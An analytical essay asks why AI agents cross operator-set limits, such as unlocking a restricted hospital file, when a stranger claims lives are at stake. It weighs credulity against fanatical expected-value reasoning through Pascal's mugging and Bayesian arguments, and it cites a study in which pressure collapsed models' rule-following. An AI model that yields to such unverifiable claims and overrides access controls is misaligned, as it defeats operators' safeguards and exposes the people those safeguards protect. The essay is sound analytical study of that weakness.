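# Why AI systems yield to high-stakes claims: credulity or fanatical expected-value reasoning

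## Two explanations for yielding to a claim of vast stakes

AI agents are language models connected to software tools that let them open files, send messages and change settings for someone. Their operators set limits, such as closing some records to them or requiring a human's approval for some commands. A person who wants an agent to cross such a limit may say that something terrible will happen if it refuses, and agents sometimes comply even though they can't check the claim. One explanation is that the agent believed the claim too readily. Another is that it doubted the claim but complied anyway, because it multiplied a small probability of disaster by an enormous harm and got a large expected loss from refusing. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

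### The restricted record

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that controls access to patient files. The agent may not open one restricted file without sign-off from a clinician it can identify. It receives a message from an unknown account claiming that three people will die tonight unless it unlocks the file at once. The agent cannot phone anyone and has no other evidence about whether the message is true.

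Hospitals need a way to override their own access controls in an emergency, often called "break-the-glass" access. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes one design, in which the system grants an override only on verified evidence of an emergency, releases the smallest relevant set of records and keeps an audit trail. The agent in this case has no such evidence, only someone's claim.

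Verbal pressure alone can make current models much less likely to follow rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often models followed regulations when an employee used one of nine kinds of pressure to get them not to. When fines were low and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) didn't tell the models to enforce the rules, an appeal to an urgent deadline cut rule-following to 9% for GPT-OSS, 8% for Mistral and zero for all the others. The employees appealed to deadlines rather than deaths, so this is only indirect evidence about claims of vast stakes. It also doesn't show why the models gave way, and they may have done so without either believing the claim or calculating the stakes.

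Philosophers use "testimony" for someone's say-so, offered as a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main dispute over when testimony justifies belief. Reductionists require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, partly because otherwise a hearer could justifiably believe any random blogger. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may presume what people tell them is true unless something indicates that it is false or unlikely. Both camps would probably agree that the agent is not justified in believing the claim in the unlock request, because it has no track record for the account and anyone who wanted the file for bad reasons would have just as much cause to mention dying patients.

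Comparing the two explanations requires treating belief as a matter of degree. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a statement. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident has a credence of 0.8. Credences are calibrated when they match how often such statements turn out true. If one in every 200 messages like this one is true, the calibrated credence is 0.005. An agent that assigns 0.6 is credulous, because it expects 120 of the 200 to be true. It may have misjudged how reliable the source is, or judged that correctly but failed to use the judgement, a distinction that *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) draws.

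Expected value turns credences into a decision. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), where u(x) is the value (“utility”) of outcome x and p its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The calculation needs a figure for the harm of unlocking the file wrongly, in exposed secrets and lost trust, so we stipulate that it equals 0.05 lives. An agent that maximises expected value complies when it expects to save more than 0.05 lives.

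| Agent | Lives claimed | Credence | Expected lives saved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | complies |
| Calibrated | 3 | 0.005 | 0.015 | refuses |
| Fanatical | 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | complies |

(Strictly, the cost falls only when the claim is false. Allowing for that changes none of the decisions.)

Over all 200 messages, refusing is the better policy for the calibrated agent. Opening the file every time would save three people once but do harm the other 199 times, for a total loss of 9.95 lives. Refusing still means that three people die in the one case where the claim is true.

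The credulous and the calibrated agent follow the same rule and differ only in a probability, so the credulous agent would refuse if its credence were corrected. Lowering the fanatical agent's credence does much less to change its decision. The claim it receives concerns a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive, so the message must be about future generations or something stranger. If the agent's credence fell by a factor of a thousand, from one in a billion to one in a trillion, it would still expect to save one life by complying, twenty times the expected loss. It would refuse only at a credence below 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Experience can hardly show whether the right credence is that low, since testing even a one-in-a-billion credence against frequencies would take billions of comparable messages. So the agent may have the probability right. It complies because its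 rule lets a large enough payoff justify acting at any probability above zero, which philosophers call fanaticism.

The calibrated agent would also be vulnerable if its credence stayed at 0.005 whatever number the message gave. It would comply with any claim of more than ten lives, so a liar would only have to write "eleven". The agent stays safe only if its credence falls as the claimed number grows, and most of the problem is working out how fast it has to fall.

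### Where the problem came from

The trillion-life claim descends from a thought experiment about an AI. In *Pascal's Mugging* (October 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a machine that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. The method gives each hypothesis a prior probability (its probability before any evidence) based on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at about one in a million.

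This is less strict than it seems, because a very short program can describe a very large number. In the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes. Yudkowsky’s mugger threatens to use “magic powers from outside the Matrix” to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The probability that he can do it is minute, but it is nowhere near as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large, so multiplying the two still gives an enormous number of expected deaths.

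A person dismisses the mugger even without being able to say which step of the argument is wrong. Yudkowsky worried that a machine running the calculation as written would not dismiss the mugger, so a philosopher who tried the mugging on it as a joke could override all its other goals. He had no solution, and wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a dialogue and credited Yudkowsky with the name. In the dialogue, Blaise Pascal maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal refuses because he puts the chance that the man will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the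 contents. Pascal sensibly refuses again, because the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

The mugger then claims magical powers. This time, before naming any figure, he asks Pascal how probable it is that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger now promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in return for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one Pascal gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

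Pascal never believes the mugger, so the dialogue is a poor model of credulity. It is less clear whether he made a mistake about probability. He lowered his credence as the promise grew when the mugger offered cash, but committed himself to one credence for every promise when the offer involved magic. A critic can say that he should have kept lowering it. But to be safe from every such offer, his credence in a promise of N days would have to stay below 1/N however large N became. In the hospital, the agent's credence in a claim of N lives would have to stay below roughly 0.05/N. The critic would have to explain why anyone is entitled to that much confidence, about every N, before looking at any evidence.

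### The exchange of December 2011

In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* (2011), LessWrong forum user XiXiDu listed Pascal's mugging among the ways an agent built on then-current theories of rationality could fail. The post recommended refusing some extraordinary conclusions even when one cannot fault the theory behind them.

Some commenters did not see the difficulty. They thought a machine sceptical of Pascal's wager (the argument that any chance of an infinite heavenly reward is worth betting on) would be no harder to build than one sceptical of other verbal offers made without evidence, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Others replied that the verbal offer only dramatised the problem. They also asked for the maxim in a form precise enough to program, because the best formal version available, Bayesian updating from simplicity-weighted priors, was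 the method that had the problem.

The sceptical side then suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) would teach agents to handle extraordinary claims, since agents that failed to investigate them would be exploited and learn from it. The other side asked whether such agents would also learn to take small gains at the risk of a rare catastrophe. This is a good objection, because training on frequent small losses teaches an agent to dismiss muggers but may also teach it to dismiss a rare disaster that is real.

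Another commenter pointed out that verbal offers are evidence, sometimes compelling evidence. The chance that a friend named Sam is roasting a turkey today may be under 1%, but if Sam calls with an invitation to a turkey dinner, it rises above 90%. For the call to do that, Sam must be about 900 times more likely to make it when there is a turkey than when there isn't. An agent that gave no weight to testimony would be useless. The unlock request is much weaker evidence than Sam's call, because a thief would write the same sentence as a desperate nurse.

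Towards the end, the two sides nearly agreed on where they differed. The sceptics argued that a claim about a vast number of victims becomes less probable as the number grows. Their opponents agreed, but replied that the probability does not fall fast enough to offset the larger stakes. The sceptics answered that, if so, the problem is in how decision theory uses utility, not in how probabilities are assigned. This distinction separates the credulous agent, which gives the claim too much probability, from the fanatical one, which gives it a reasonable probability but still yields because the stakes are so large.

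The sceptics seem right about the three-life message. It is an unsupported offer like any other, and an agent can handle it by knowing roughly how often such offers are honest. Their machine would probably reject many vast claims too, since a deployed agent mostly meets such claims in messages from people. But the other side was right about the theory. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky conceded that his original post had not made clear that the problem was general and did not depend on a mugger. An agent that sums over every hypothesis it can describe will find, without being prompted, tiny chances of affecting 3↑↑↑3 people, then tinier chances of affecting far more, and the contributions to the sum keep growing. Its expected utilities therefore never converge, even if it has been taught to distrust strangers.

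In a comment under XiXiDu's post, Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who rejects a conclusion should be able to identify the premise or step they reject. Another commenter disagreed, saying that one can know a perpetual-motion machine won't run even if one hasn't found the flaw in its design. That reasoning may be enough for someone deciding whether to pay a mugger, but it is less useful to an engineer, who has to change something specific.

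### High stakes and tiny probabilities

By then Yudkowsky had been objecting to a looser use of these ideas for some years. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) he complained that people invoke Pascal's wager as soon as an argument mentions a big payoff. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. When someone says it might yield a thousand extra years of life, others call this Pascal's wager without asking whether the probability is small. On his account the wager fails because its probability is tiny and because equally improbable gods would punish the same act, not because the reward is large. A reader can accept this point and still think him far too hopeful about cryonics. In *Pascal's Muggle* he regretted having invented the term "Pascal's mugging", since people had come to use it for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes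 charitable appeal, whatever its probability.

The hospital agent can make the same mistake by treating every high-stakes claim as a trick, which would lead it to turn away real emergencies along with false ones. If opening the file loses 0.05 lives in expectation, a claim that doing so will save three lives justifies opening it once the agent's credence in the claim passes about 1 in 60. If the message came through a channel where one such plea in 50 is genuine, complying would be ordinary prudence, not a case of Pascal's mugging.

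People disagree about how small a probability has to be before the problem arises. Yudkowsky thinks it has to be extremely small. He objected that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ happy days was too small to make the point, because he would willingly put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. The penalty for complexity is then enough on its own to reject the offer. To outweigh that penalty, the mugger would have to promise something like a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

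By that standard the trillion-life claim is not a true Pascal's mugging. A story that takes 45 bits to specify already has a prior below the 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ threshold at which the fanatical agent would refuse, and a story about powers from outside the universe surely takes more. A message from an unknown account does little to raise that probability. A credence of 10⁻⁹ in such a story is therefore far too high, and the agent has made a mistake about probability. But if the message concerns an engineered plague that would end humanity, and the trillion lives are those of later generations, the claim needs no new physics and one in a billion is not obviously too high. Anyone who still thinks the agent should keep the file shut will have to object to multiplying the probability by the number of lives.

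## The case that models trust unverifiable claims too much

A credulous agent believes the sender too much, then weighs the costs and benefits properly. Measuring its error requires a standard for how much belief a message deserves.

### What a message is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives such a standard. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

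odds after the message = odds before it × (chance of the message if the claim is true ÷ chance of the message if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the hospital agent's case, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance on a given night that patients' lives depend on the restricted file, and that someone is 50 times more likely to send the message in a real emergency than without one. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 200, so a calibrated agent's credence is about 0.005. The message has raised that credence fiftyfold, but refusing is still the better choice.

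The credulous agent's credence of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2. To reach those odds from the same starting point, it would have to treat the message as about 15,000 times more likely in a real emergency. An agent making that error needs to learn how often people lie about emergencies. Or it might get the ratio of 50 right but wrongly suppose that such emergencies happen on 3% of nights, in which case it needs to learn how often hospitals have them.

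What people stand to gain affects how often they would send the message if it were false. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Someone draws one number from an urn that holds a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one number to another, then when a different number was drawn, a lying witness would say 79 only once in 999 times. The announcement therefore has a 9/10 probability of being true, although 79 had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn.

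Laplace then supposed that the witness had a stake in reporting 79, large enough that one lie in nine would name that number. The credence falls to 9/120, or 0.075. The witness still lies only one time in ten, but the stake cuts the likelihood ratio from 8,991 to 81. The credence is even lower when only one lie is possible. If the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness reports a white ball, the credence should be 9/1008, which is under 1%.

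The unlock request resembles these later cases, since few stories other than one about dying patients would get the file opened. An agent that judges the claim only by how honest people are in general will get the wrong answer, because it also needs to consider how useful this particular lie would be.

### Why a larger number should not help

A liar can write "three hundred" as easily as "three", while the facts limit what an honest sender can write. In a comment under *Pascal’s Mugging* in 2007, the economist Robin Hanson suggested assuming that the harm a random person claims to control has little correlation with the harm that actually happens. (The leverage penalty, a prior that shrinks as the number of people affected grows, came out of this remark.)

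In the hospital example, suppose emergencies that threaten thirty patients are a tenth as common as those that threaten three, and liars name the two figures equally often. Credence in the thirty-life claim should then be about 0.0005, a tenth of the credence in the three-life claim. Unlocking the file saves 0.015 lives in expectation either way, so a liar gains nothing by raising the figure. If liars prefer large figures because they work, credence should fall by more than a factor of ten, and the larger claim becomes a weaker reason to comply than the smaller one.

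Laplace used the same reasoning against Pascal's wager. He compared the promise of endless happy lives to a report that the highest number was drawn from an urn, made by a witness with a strong motive to say so. If the urn holds *n* numbers, and the witness lies with probability *q* and names the highest number in half of those lies, the credence that it was really drawn is below 1/(1 + *nq*/2). Multiplying that credence by *n* lives gives an expected number of lives below 2/*q*, however large *n* is. If the witness lies one time in ten, the promise of a trillion lives is worth fewer than 20.

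Saving twenty lives would still be ample reason to unlock a file, so the agent also needs a realistic estimate of how often strangers lie. The urn also relies on the strong assumption that every number in it has the same initial chance, 1/*n*, so a promise of a trillion lives has a one in a trillion chance of being true before anyone makes it.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar result with a different argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing with donors who took rough estimates of a charity's impact at face value. He pointed out that a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A sensible diner adjusts the first average towards the rating of a typical restaurant, and adjusts it more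 when there are fewer reviews.

Applied to the mugger, the adjustment goes like this. Experience gives a person a prior for how much good an action does, which Karnofsky modelled as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone now estimates the value of paying the mugger at X, but so roughly that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule averages the two figures, weighting each by one over its standard deviation squared. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the analysis for GiveWell.) The prior's 0 gets a weight of 1 and the estimate gets 1/X²:

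adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²)

This reaches its highest value, 0.5, at X = 1 and falls to about 0.1 at X = 10. Karnofsky concluded that a threat to harm one person should count for more than a threat to harm 100, which should count for more than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

He contrasted this with assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and multiplying X by the remaining 0.01%, which sounds like a severe discount.

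| Claimed value X | After a flat 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The flat discount is too harsh on small claims and far too lenient on large ones, and anyone who knows about it can overcome it by claiming larger stakes.

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on his assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 1 whatever the estimate, the adjusted value would be X/2, and bigger claims would always count for more. His assumption seems fair for a figure that somebody may have made up on the spot. The bell curve is harder to defend, because it puts the chance of an action worth more than ten standard deviations at less than one in 10²³, which nearly rules out vast stakes in advance. The philosopher Toby Ord objected in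 the comments that the mugger's case does not follow such a distribution. Under a prior that gives extreme values more probability, the adjusted value need not shrink as the claim grows.

Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting. He thought the real dispute was over how to calculate expected value, since few people in the debate doubted that one should maximise it. If the credulity explanation is right, models also go wrong in how they calculate expected value. The shape of the prior hardly matters for claims about three patients or thirty, because a hospital can count how often such emergencies happen.

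### Epistemic vigilance

People rarely do these sums. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued that humans instead have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for avoiding misinformation from others. People use them to assess both the source and the content of what they hear, and a vigilant listener accepts whatever withstands scrutiny. They worried less about speakers' competence than about their motives, because others are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, but a speaker who wants to produce some effect does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false.

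Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already trust a kind speaker over a malevolent one, about a year before children understand that what a liar tells them is false. Adults also consider a speaker's incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible when they learn that it was privately funded. It also reports recent work in which a Bayesian model that includes inferences about the adviser's mind best explained how people discount advice. An AI agent that gave less weight to a self-interested plea would be doing what people already do.

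Training is one of several reasons a language model might not question what it is told. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of epistemic vigilance to language models in *Correction or Manipulation?* and note that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In that kind of training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An answer that questions the user's premise probably looks unhelpful more often than not, and in most conversations the premise is true anyway. Accepting premises therefore earns reward nearly all the time, and the training may contain few cases where it does harm.

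The model also usually knows nothing about the speaker. Sperber and colleagues report that vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has raised several false alarms. To do this, they need to have heard the earlier calls. An agent reading a message from an unknown account has no such history, so it can judge only the wording, which a liar controls.

A human clerk who got the unlock request could phone the ward to check it. Laplace's arithmetic shows how much a second, independent source can help. Suppose two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, each report the same number drawn from an urn of a hundred. If they have not colluded, the probability that they are right is 2079/2080. A second message that the same person may have written, or a citation that the agent cannot look up, adds very little evidence.

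Models may also judge people's motives too favorably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared Gemma and Claude models' ratings of motives with those of human participants and found the bias its title describes. If that bias carries over to strangers' messages, a model would underestimate how often people send such pleas in bad faith and therefore overestimate the likelihood ratio.

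This evidence makes credulity plausible but doesn't show that it explains any particular case of yielding. In the experiments of Basta and colleagues, users disputed answers to benchmark questions or asked for changes to a customer's account. They applied pressure through claimed authority, repetition and citations, but never claimed that the stakes were vast. Models also varied, and only the GPT-6 models showed good discrimination. A model may also agree with a user without believing them, so the habit of agreeing supports the credulity explanation only if it raises the model's credence in the user's claim.

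### What credulity predicts

If an agent complies because it is credulous, it should assign the claim a high probability. In the hospital case, "high" means above about 1 in 60, the threshold at which a claim that three lives are at stake justifies opening the file. Researchers can ask a model for its probability before it acts, but its answer may differ from whatever drives its decision.

Modest claims should also work better than absurd ones. An agent that judges content reasonably well but underrates a sender's motive to lie will be most exposed to ordinary stories, such as three patients who need a file tonight, and should dismiss a sender who claims powers from outside the universe. This prediction fails for an agent that judges neither source nor content. If its credence stays at 0.6 whatever the story, it will yield more readily as the number of lives said to be at stake rises, just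 as a fanatical agent would, and only the level of credence will distinguish the two.

Finally, if credulity explains the compliance, correcting the agent's credence should stop it. Suppose the operator truthfully tells the agent that the hospital's logs show one genuine emergency for every 200 such messages, and gives no instruction. A credulous agent that accepts this figure will refuse the three-life request, as the calibrated agent does. If the agent accepts the figure and opens the file anyway, credulity does not explain its behaviour. Fanaticism would not explain it either, because at those odds three lives are too few to justify opening the file.

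### Is trust the right starting point?

Non-reductionists hold that hearers may presume testimony is true, so they would resist calling a model faulty for being trusting. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that God gave people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. He called the disposition to believe the Principle of Credulity and thought people were entitled to follow it. A common argument for such views is that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings if most of what people said with them were false.

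The credulity explanation is compatible with nearly all of this. Laplace's first witness had nothing to gain from naming 79, so he deserved belief even though what he reported had been very improbable. Most of what users tell a model is similar. They gain nothing, for example, by lying about which version of a program they have installed. But the general honesty of testimony is a poor guide to messages that ask an agent to cross a limit for a reason it cannot check. People with bad reasons for crossing limits have to send such messages, so they make up a larger share of the senders. An obvious motive to lie is also a sign that a claim may be false, and non-reductionists let such signs override the presumption in favor of testimony.

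Some psychologists go further and argue that people cannot help believing a claim at first. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told participants they would learn words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, the participants tended to remember false sentences as true. This suggests that acceptance comes first and rejection takes extra effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Later experimenters used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

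Sperber and colleagues also ask how someone who trusts by default would notice when to stop. They compare communication to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they keep some track of where others are heading and watch more closely when somebody moves oddly. An agent that worked this way would believe users about most things, but would lightly check every message for signs that the sender wanted an exception. It would have to check before it had any suspicions, because it would only become suspicious by checking.

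### The credence that remains

An agent that gave every claim exactly the credence the evidence warranted would refuse the three-life request unless something supported it. But even a tiny credence in the trillion-life claim could still make it comply. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* divides the puzzle into an epistemological flaw in the agent and a separate problem about events with low probability and high payoff. Better calibration fixes the flaw but doesn't solve the separate problem.

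A defender of the credulity explanation can answer that vast claims warrant credences low enough to cancel their stakes. Laplace's urn and Karnofsky's bell curve both give this result, but in each case it depends on the choice of prior. The prior in *Pascal's Mugging*, which penalises only complexity, does not shrink fast enough as the stakes grow.

A prior that does shrink fast enough has a drawback, which Yudkowsky described in *Pascal's Muggle*. A shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the listener puts the chance that this is true below one in a googolplex. If the stranger then conjures up a giant silhouette, the listener apparently still has to treat the offer as bogus. Even if the chance of hallucinating the silhouette were only one in a trillion, seeing it could multiply the odds by at most a trillion, which makes no noticeable difference to odds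 that long. A credence is hard to call well calibrated if nothing a person could ever see would raise it to a serious level.

The defender might also reply that the agent can't learn from a stranger's word which choice would save a trillion lives, since opening the file might be what kills them. If the two possibilities were equally likely, they would cancel, and the agent could ignore the message. But they would have to cancel almost perfectly. The sender did ask for the file to be opened, and people mean what they say a little more often than they mean the opposite. If the probability that opening the file saves the trillion is just one in ten trillion higher than the probability that it kills them, the agent expects to save 0.1 lives by complying, twice what it needs.

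## The case that the decision rule gives tiny probabilities too much weight

An agent can judge accurately how likely a message is to be true and still open the file, because it multiplies that probability by a trillion lives. The second explanation is that this multiplication is the mistake.

### What Fanaticism claims

*In defence of fanaticism*, a 2022 paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, defines Fanaticism by comparing two options. The safe option brings a modest value v for certain, while the risky one brings an enormous value V with a tiny probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the view that for every ε above zero and every finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better.

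Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000. If the money goes to a malaria charity, it will certainly prevent one death. The donor could instead fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and this would still be true if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this conclusion goes against his own intuition, but he defends it.

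Maximising expected value implies Fanaticism if values have no ceiling. The risky option has an expected value of εV, which exceeds v whenever V is greater than v/ε, and without a ceiling there is always such a V. For the hospital agent, v is 0.05 lives, so at a credence of one in a billion, any claim of more than 50 million lives gives the risky option the higher expected value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that an expected-value maximiser whose values do have a ceiling is not fanatical.

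High-stakes claims more often warn of harm than promise good, but the arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states the fanatical principle for both goods and harms. The version for harms is that, for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

### Why a good prior does not help

Fanaticism would do little harm if a claim's probability always fell as fast as its stakes rose. An example from Yudkowsky shows that under a complexity-based prior, the probability can fall far more slowly.

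Suppose a stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives with powers from outside the universe. The offer takes one sentence of English, but a program that generated the whole scenario would have to contain the laws of the outer universe and whatever state of mind led the stranger to make the offer. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes that this takes more than 332 bits. A story that takes 332 bits to specify has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a longer one has a lower prior, so the expected number of lives saved would be below one.

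The stranger then raises the offer to a googolplex. That number is also short to describe, so the prior falls only a little further. Suppose the first story takes 400 bits and the second takes 450:

| Lives offered | Bits | Prior | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| a googol | 400 | about 10⁻¹²⁰ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| a googolplex | 450 | about 10⁻¹³⁵ | still roughly a googolplex |

The last figure would fall below one only if the second story took more than a googol bits, and a googol is 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the 3↑↑↑↑3 lives in *Pascal's Mugging*, the story would have to take vastly more bits.

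None of these steps involves believing the stranger or misapplying the prior. Even if an agent follows the prior exactly, the largest numbers it can describe will determine its choices.

Yudkowsky adds that stakes of up to about 10⁸⁰, the number of atoms within range of our telescopes, should not cause this trouble, and a trillion lives is far below that. But the sender could claim a googolplex of lives instead, so an agent that is safe only from the smaller claim is still vulnerable.

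### Sums with no answer

A mathematical result supports Yudkowsky's worry that an agent's expected utilities may never converge. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) discusses a coin game that shows how this can happen. The pot starts at $2 and doubles with each head, and the player collects it at the first tail. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the sum has no finite value. Someone who maximises expected money would therefore pay any finite price to play, although every actual game ends with a finite prize.

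The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that something similar happens to an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. If a computer can calculate its utility function, its expected utilities converge only when that function is bounded. Two years later de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over many rounds. The later theorem has three main conditions:

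- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a lower limit for that probability from the environment's description. A complexity-based prior can meet this condition.
- The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any chosen amount of it.

The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined.

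The proof uses a function B(n) that is roughly the largest output among the first n computer programs that finish running. Any function a computer can calculate falls below B(n) for infinitely many n. The lower limits on the probabilities are computable, so they cannot shrink as fast as B grows. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility at least as large as one divided by their probability, and each adds at least 1 to the sum, like the terms in the coin game. De Blanc also builds these environments to match everything the agent has seen so far, so no amount of experience rules them all out.

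De Blanc thought the second condition was the most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares whether patients live, and not just whether it sees reports that they did. Such an agent's expected utilities may or may not converge, depending on its utility function. He listed other ways to avoid the result, such as ignoring some computable environments, and thought bounding utility might be the simplest.

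An agent can have a well-defined utility function and still have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior of this kind, to general utility functions. In one example, the agent benefits from eventually taking a certain action, but always benefits more by waiting another step, so no policy is best. The paper therefore requires a form of continuity in the utility function.

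An undefined sum does not rank opening the file above refusing, so it gives an agent no reason to open it. But no real agent sums over every program. It considers a few possibilities, and if one involves a googolplex of lives, that one will determine its decision. A stranger can add such a possibility just by sending a message.

Hiller and Hasan argue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that when an offer draws attention to a tiny chance of a great reward, one can discount that chance if there are many other, symmetric possibilities. Their "many muggers" resemble the many gods that critics invoke against Pascal's wager. The proposal keeps classical decision theory, but the sender's request still upsets the symmetry slightly, enough to sway an expected-value maximiser with unbounded utility.

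### Making the claimed number cancel

The leverage penalty attacks the problem through the prior. Hanson's reasoning is that few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others. If N people depend on somebody's choice, only a handful can be that somebody, so a person picked at random has a chance of roughly 1/N of being one of them. The expected number of lives saved, once a message has arrived with likelihood ratio L, is then about

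N × (1/N) × L = L

The claimed number drops out, and only the strength of the evidence matters.

This penalty is not enough by itself. With the likelihood ratio of 50 used earlier for the hospital message, the agent would expect to save 50 lives whatever number the sender wrote, so it would open the file. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem in one of his dialogues, where the listener gives the mugger's offer a probability of exactly one in 3↑↑↑3. The mugger replies that this still saves one life, on average, for five dollars. The listener then bargains the price down to a penny for a smaller number of lives.

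Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. If the story takes 45 bits to specify, the hospital agent expects to save 50 × 2⁻⁴⁵ lives, or about a trillionth of a life, so it keeps the file shut. The combination should also make the sum converge, because each hypothesis adds an amount that shrinks with its complexity.

The "Muggle" objection is that no evidence could persuade an agent that applies the leverage penalty that a googolplex of lives depends on what it does. The objection applies to scientific theories as well as to strangers who conjure up silhouettes. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, whose existence depends on whether humanity survives. A colleague who applies the penalty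 has to reject the equations, however well they fit, because accepting them would take around a googol bits of evidence, far more than anyone's senses could deliver in a lifetime.

This difficulty does not arise for stakes on the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky puts the prior chance of being among the hundred billion humans who decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of life at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior requires roughly 226 bits of evidence, less than a person takes in during one second of looking around a room. So the penalty would not make an agent dismiss a real danger of human extinction.

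Yudkowsky also found that the objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose the silhouette appears, and the listener had put the chance of seeing it at one in a billion. The penalised probability that the mugger is honest rises a billionfold. It remains unimaginably small, but multiplying it by the claimed number now gives a billion expected lives. The listener therefore responds to the evidence by paying, while still practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky disliked this combination. He preferred an agent that would take such a shock as a sign that its prior had been wrong and reconsider it. He admitted that he had not fully specified how this would work, and later called the problem wide open.

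### Every alternative has a cost

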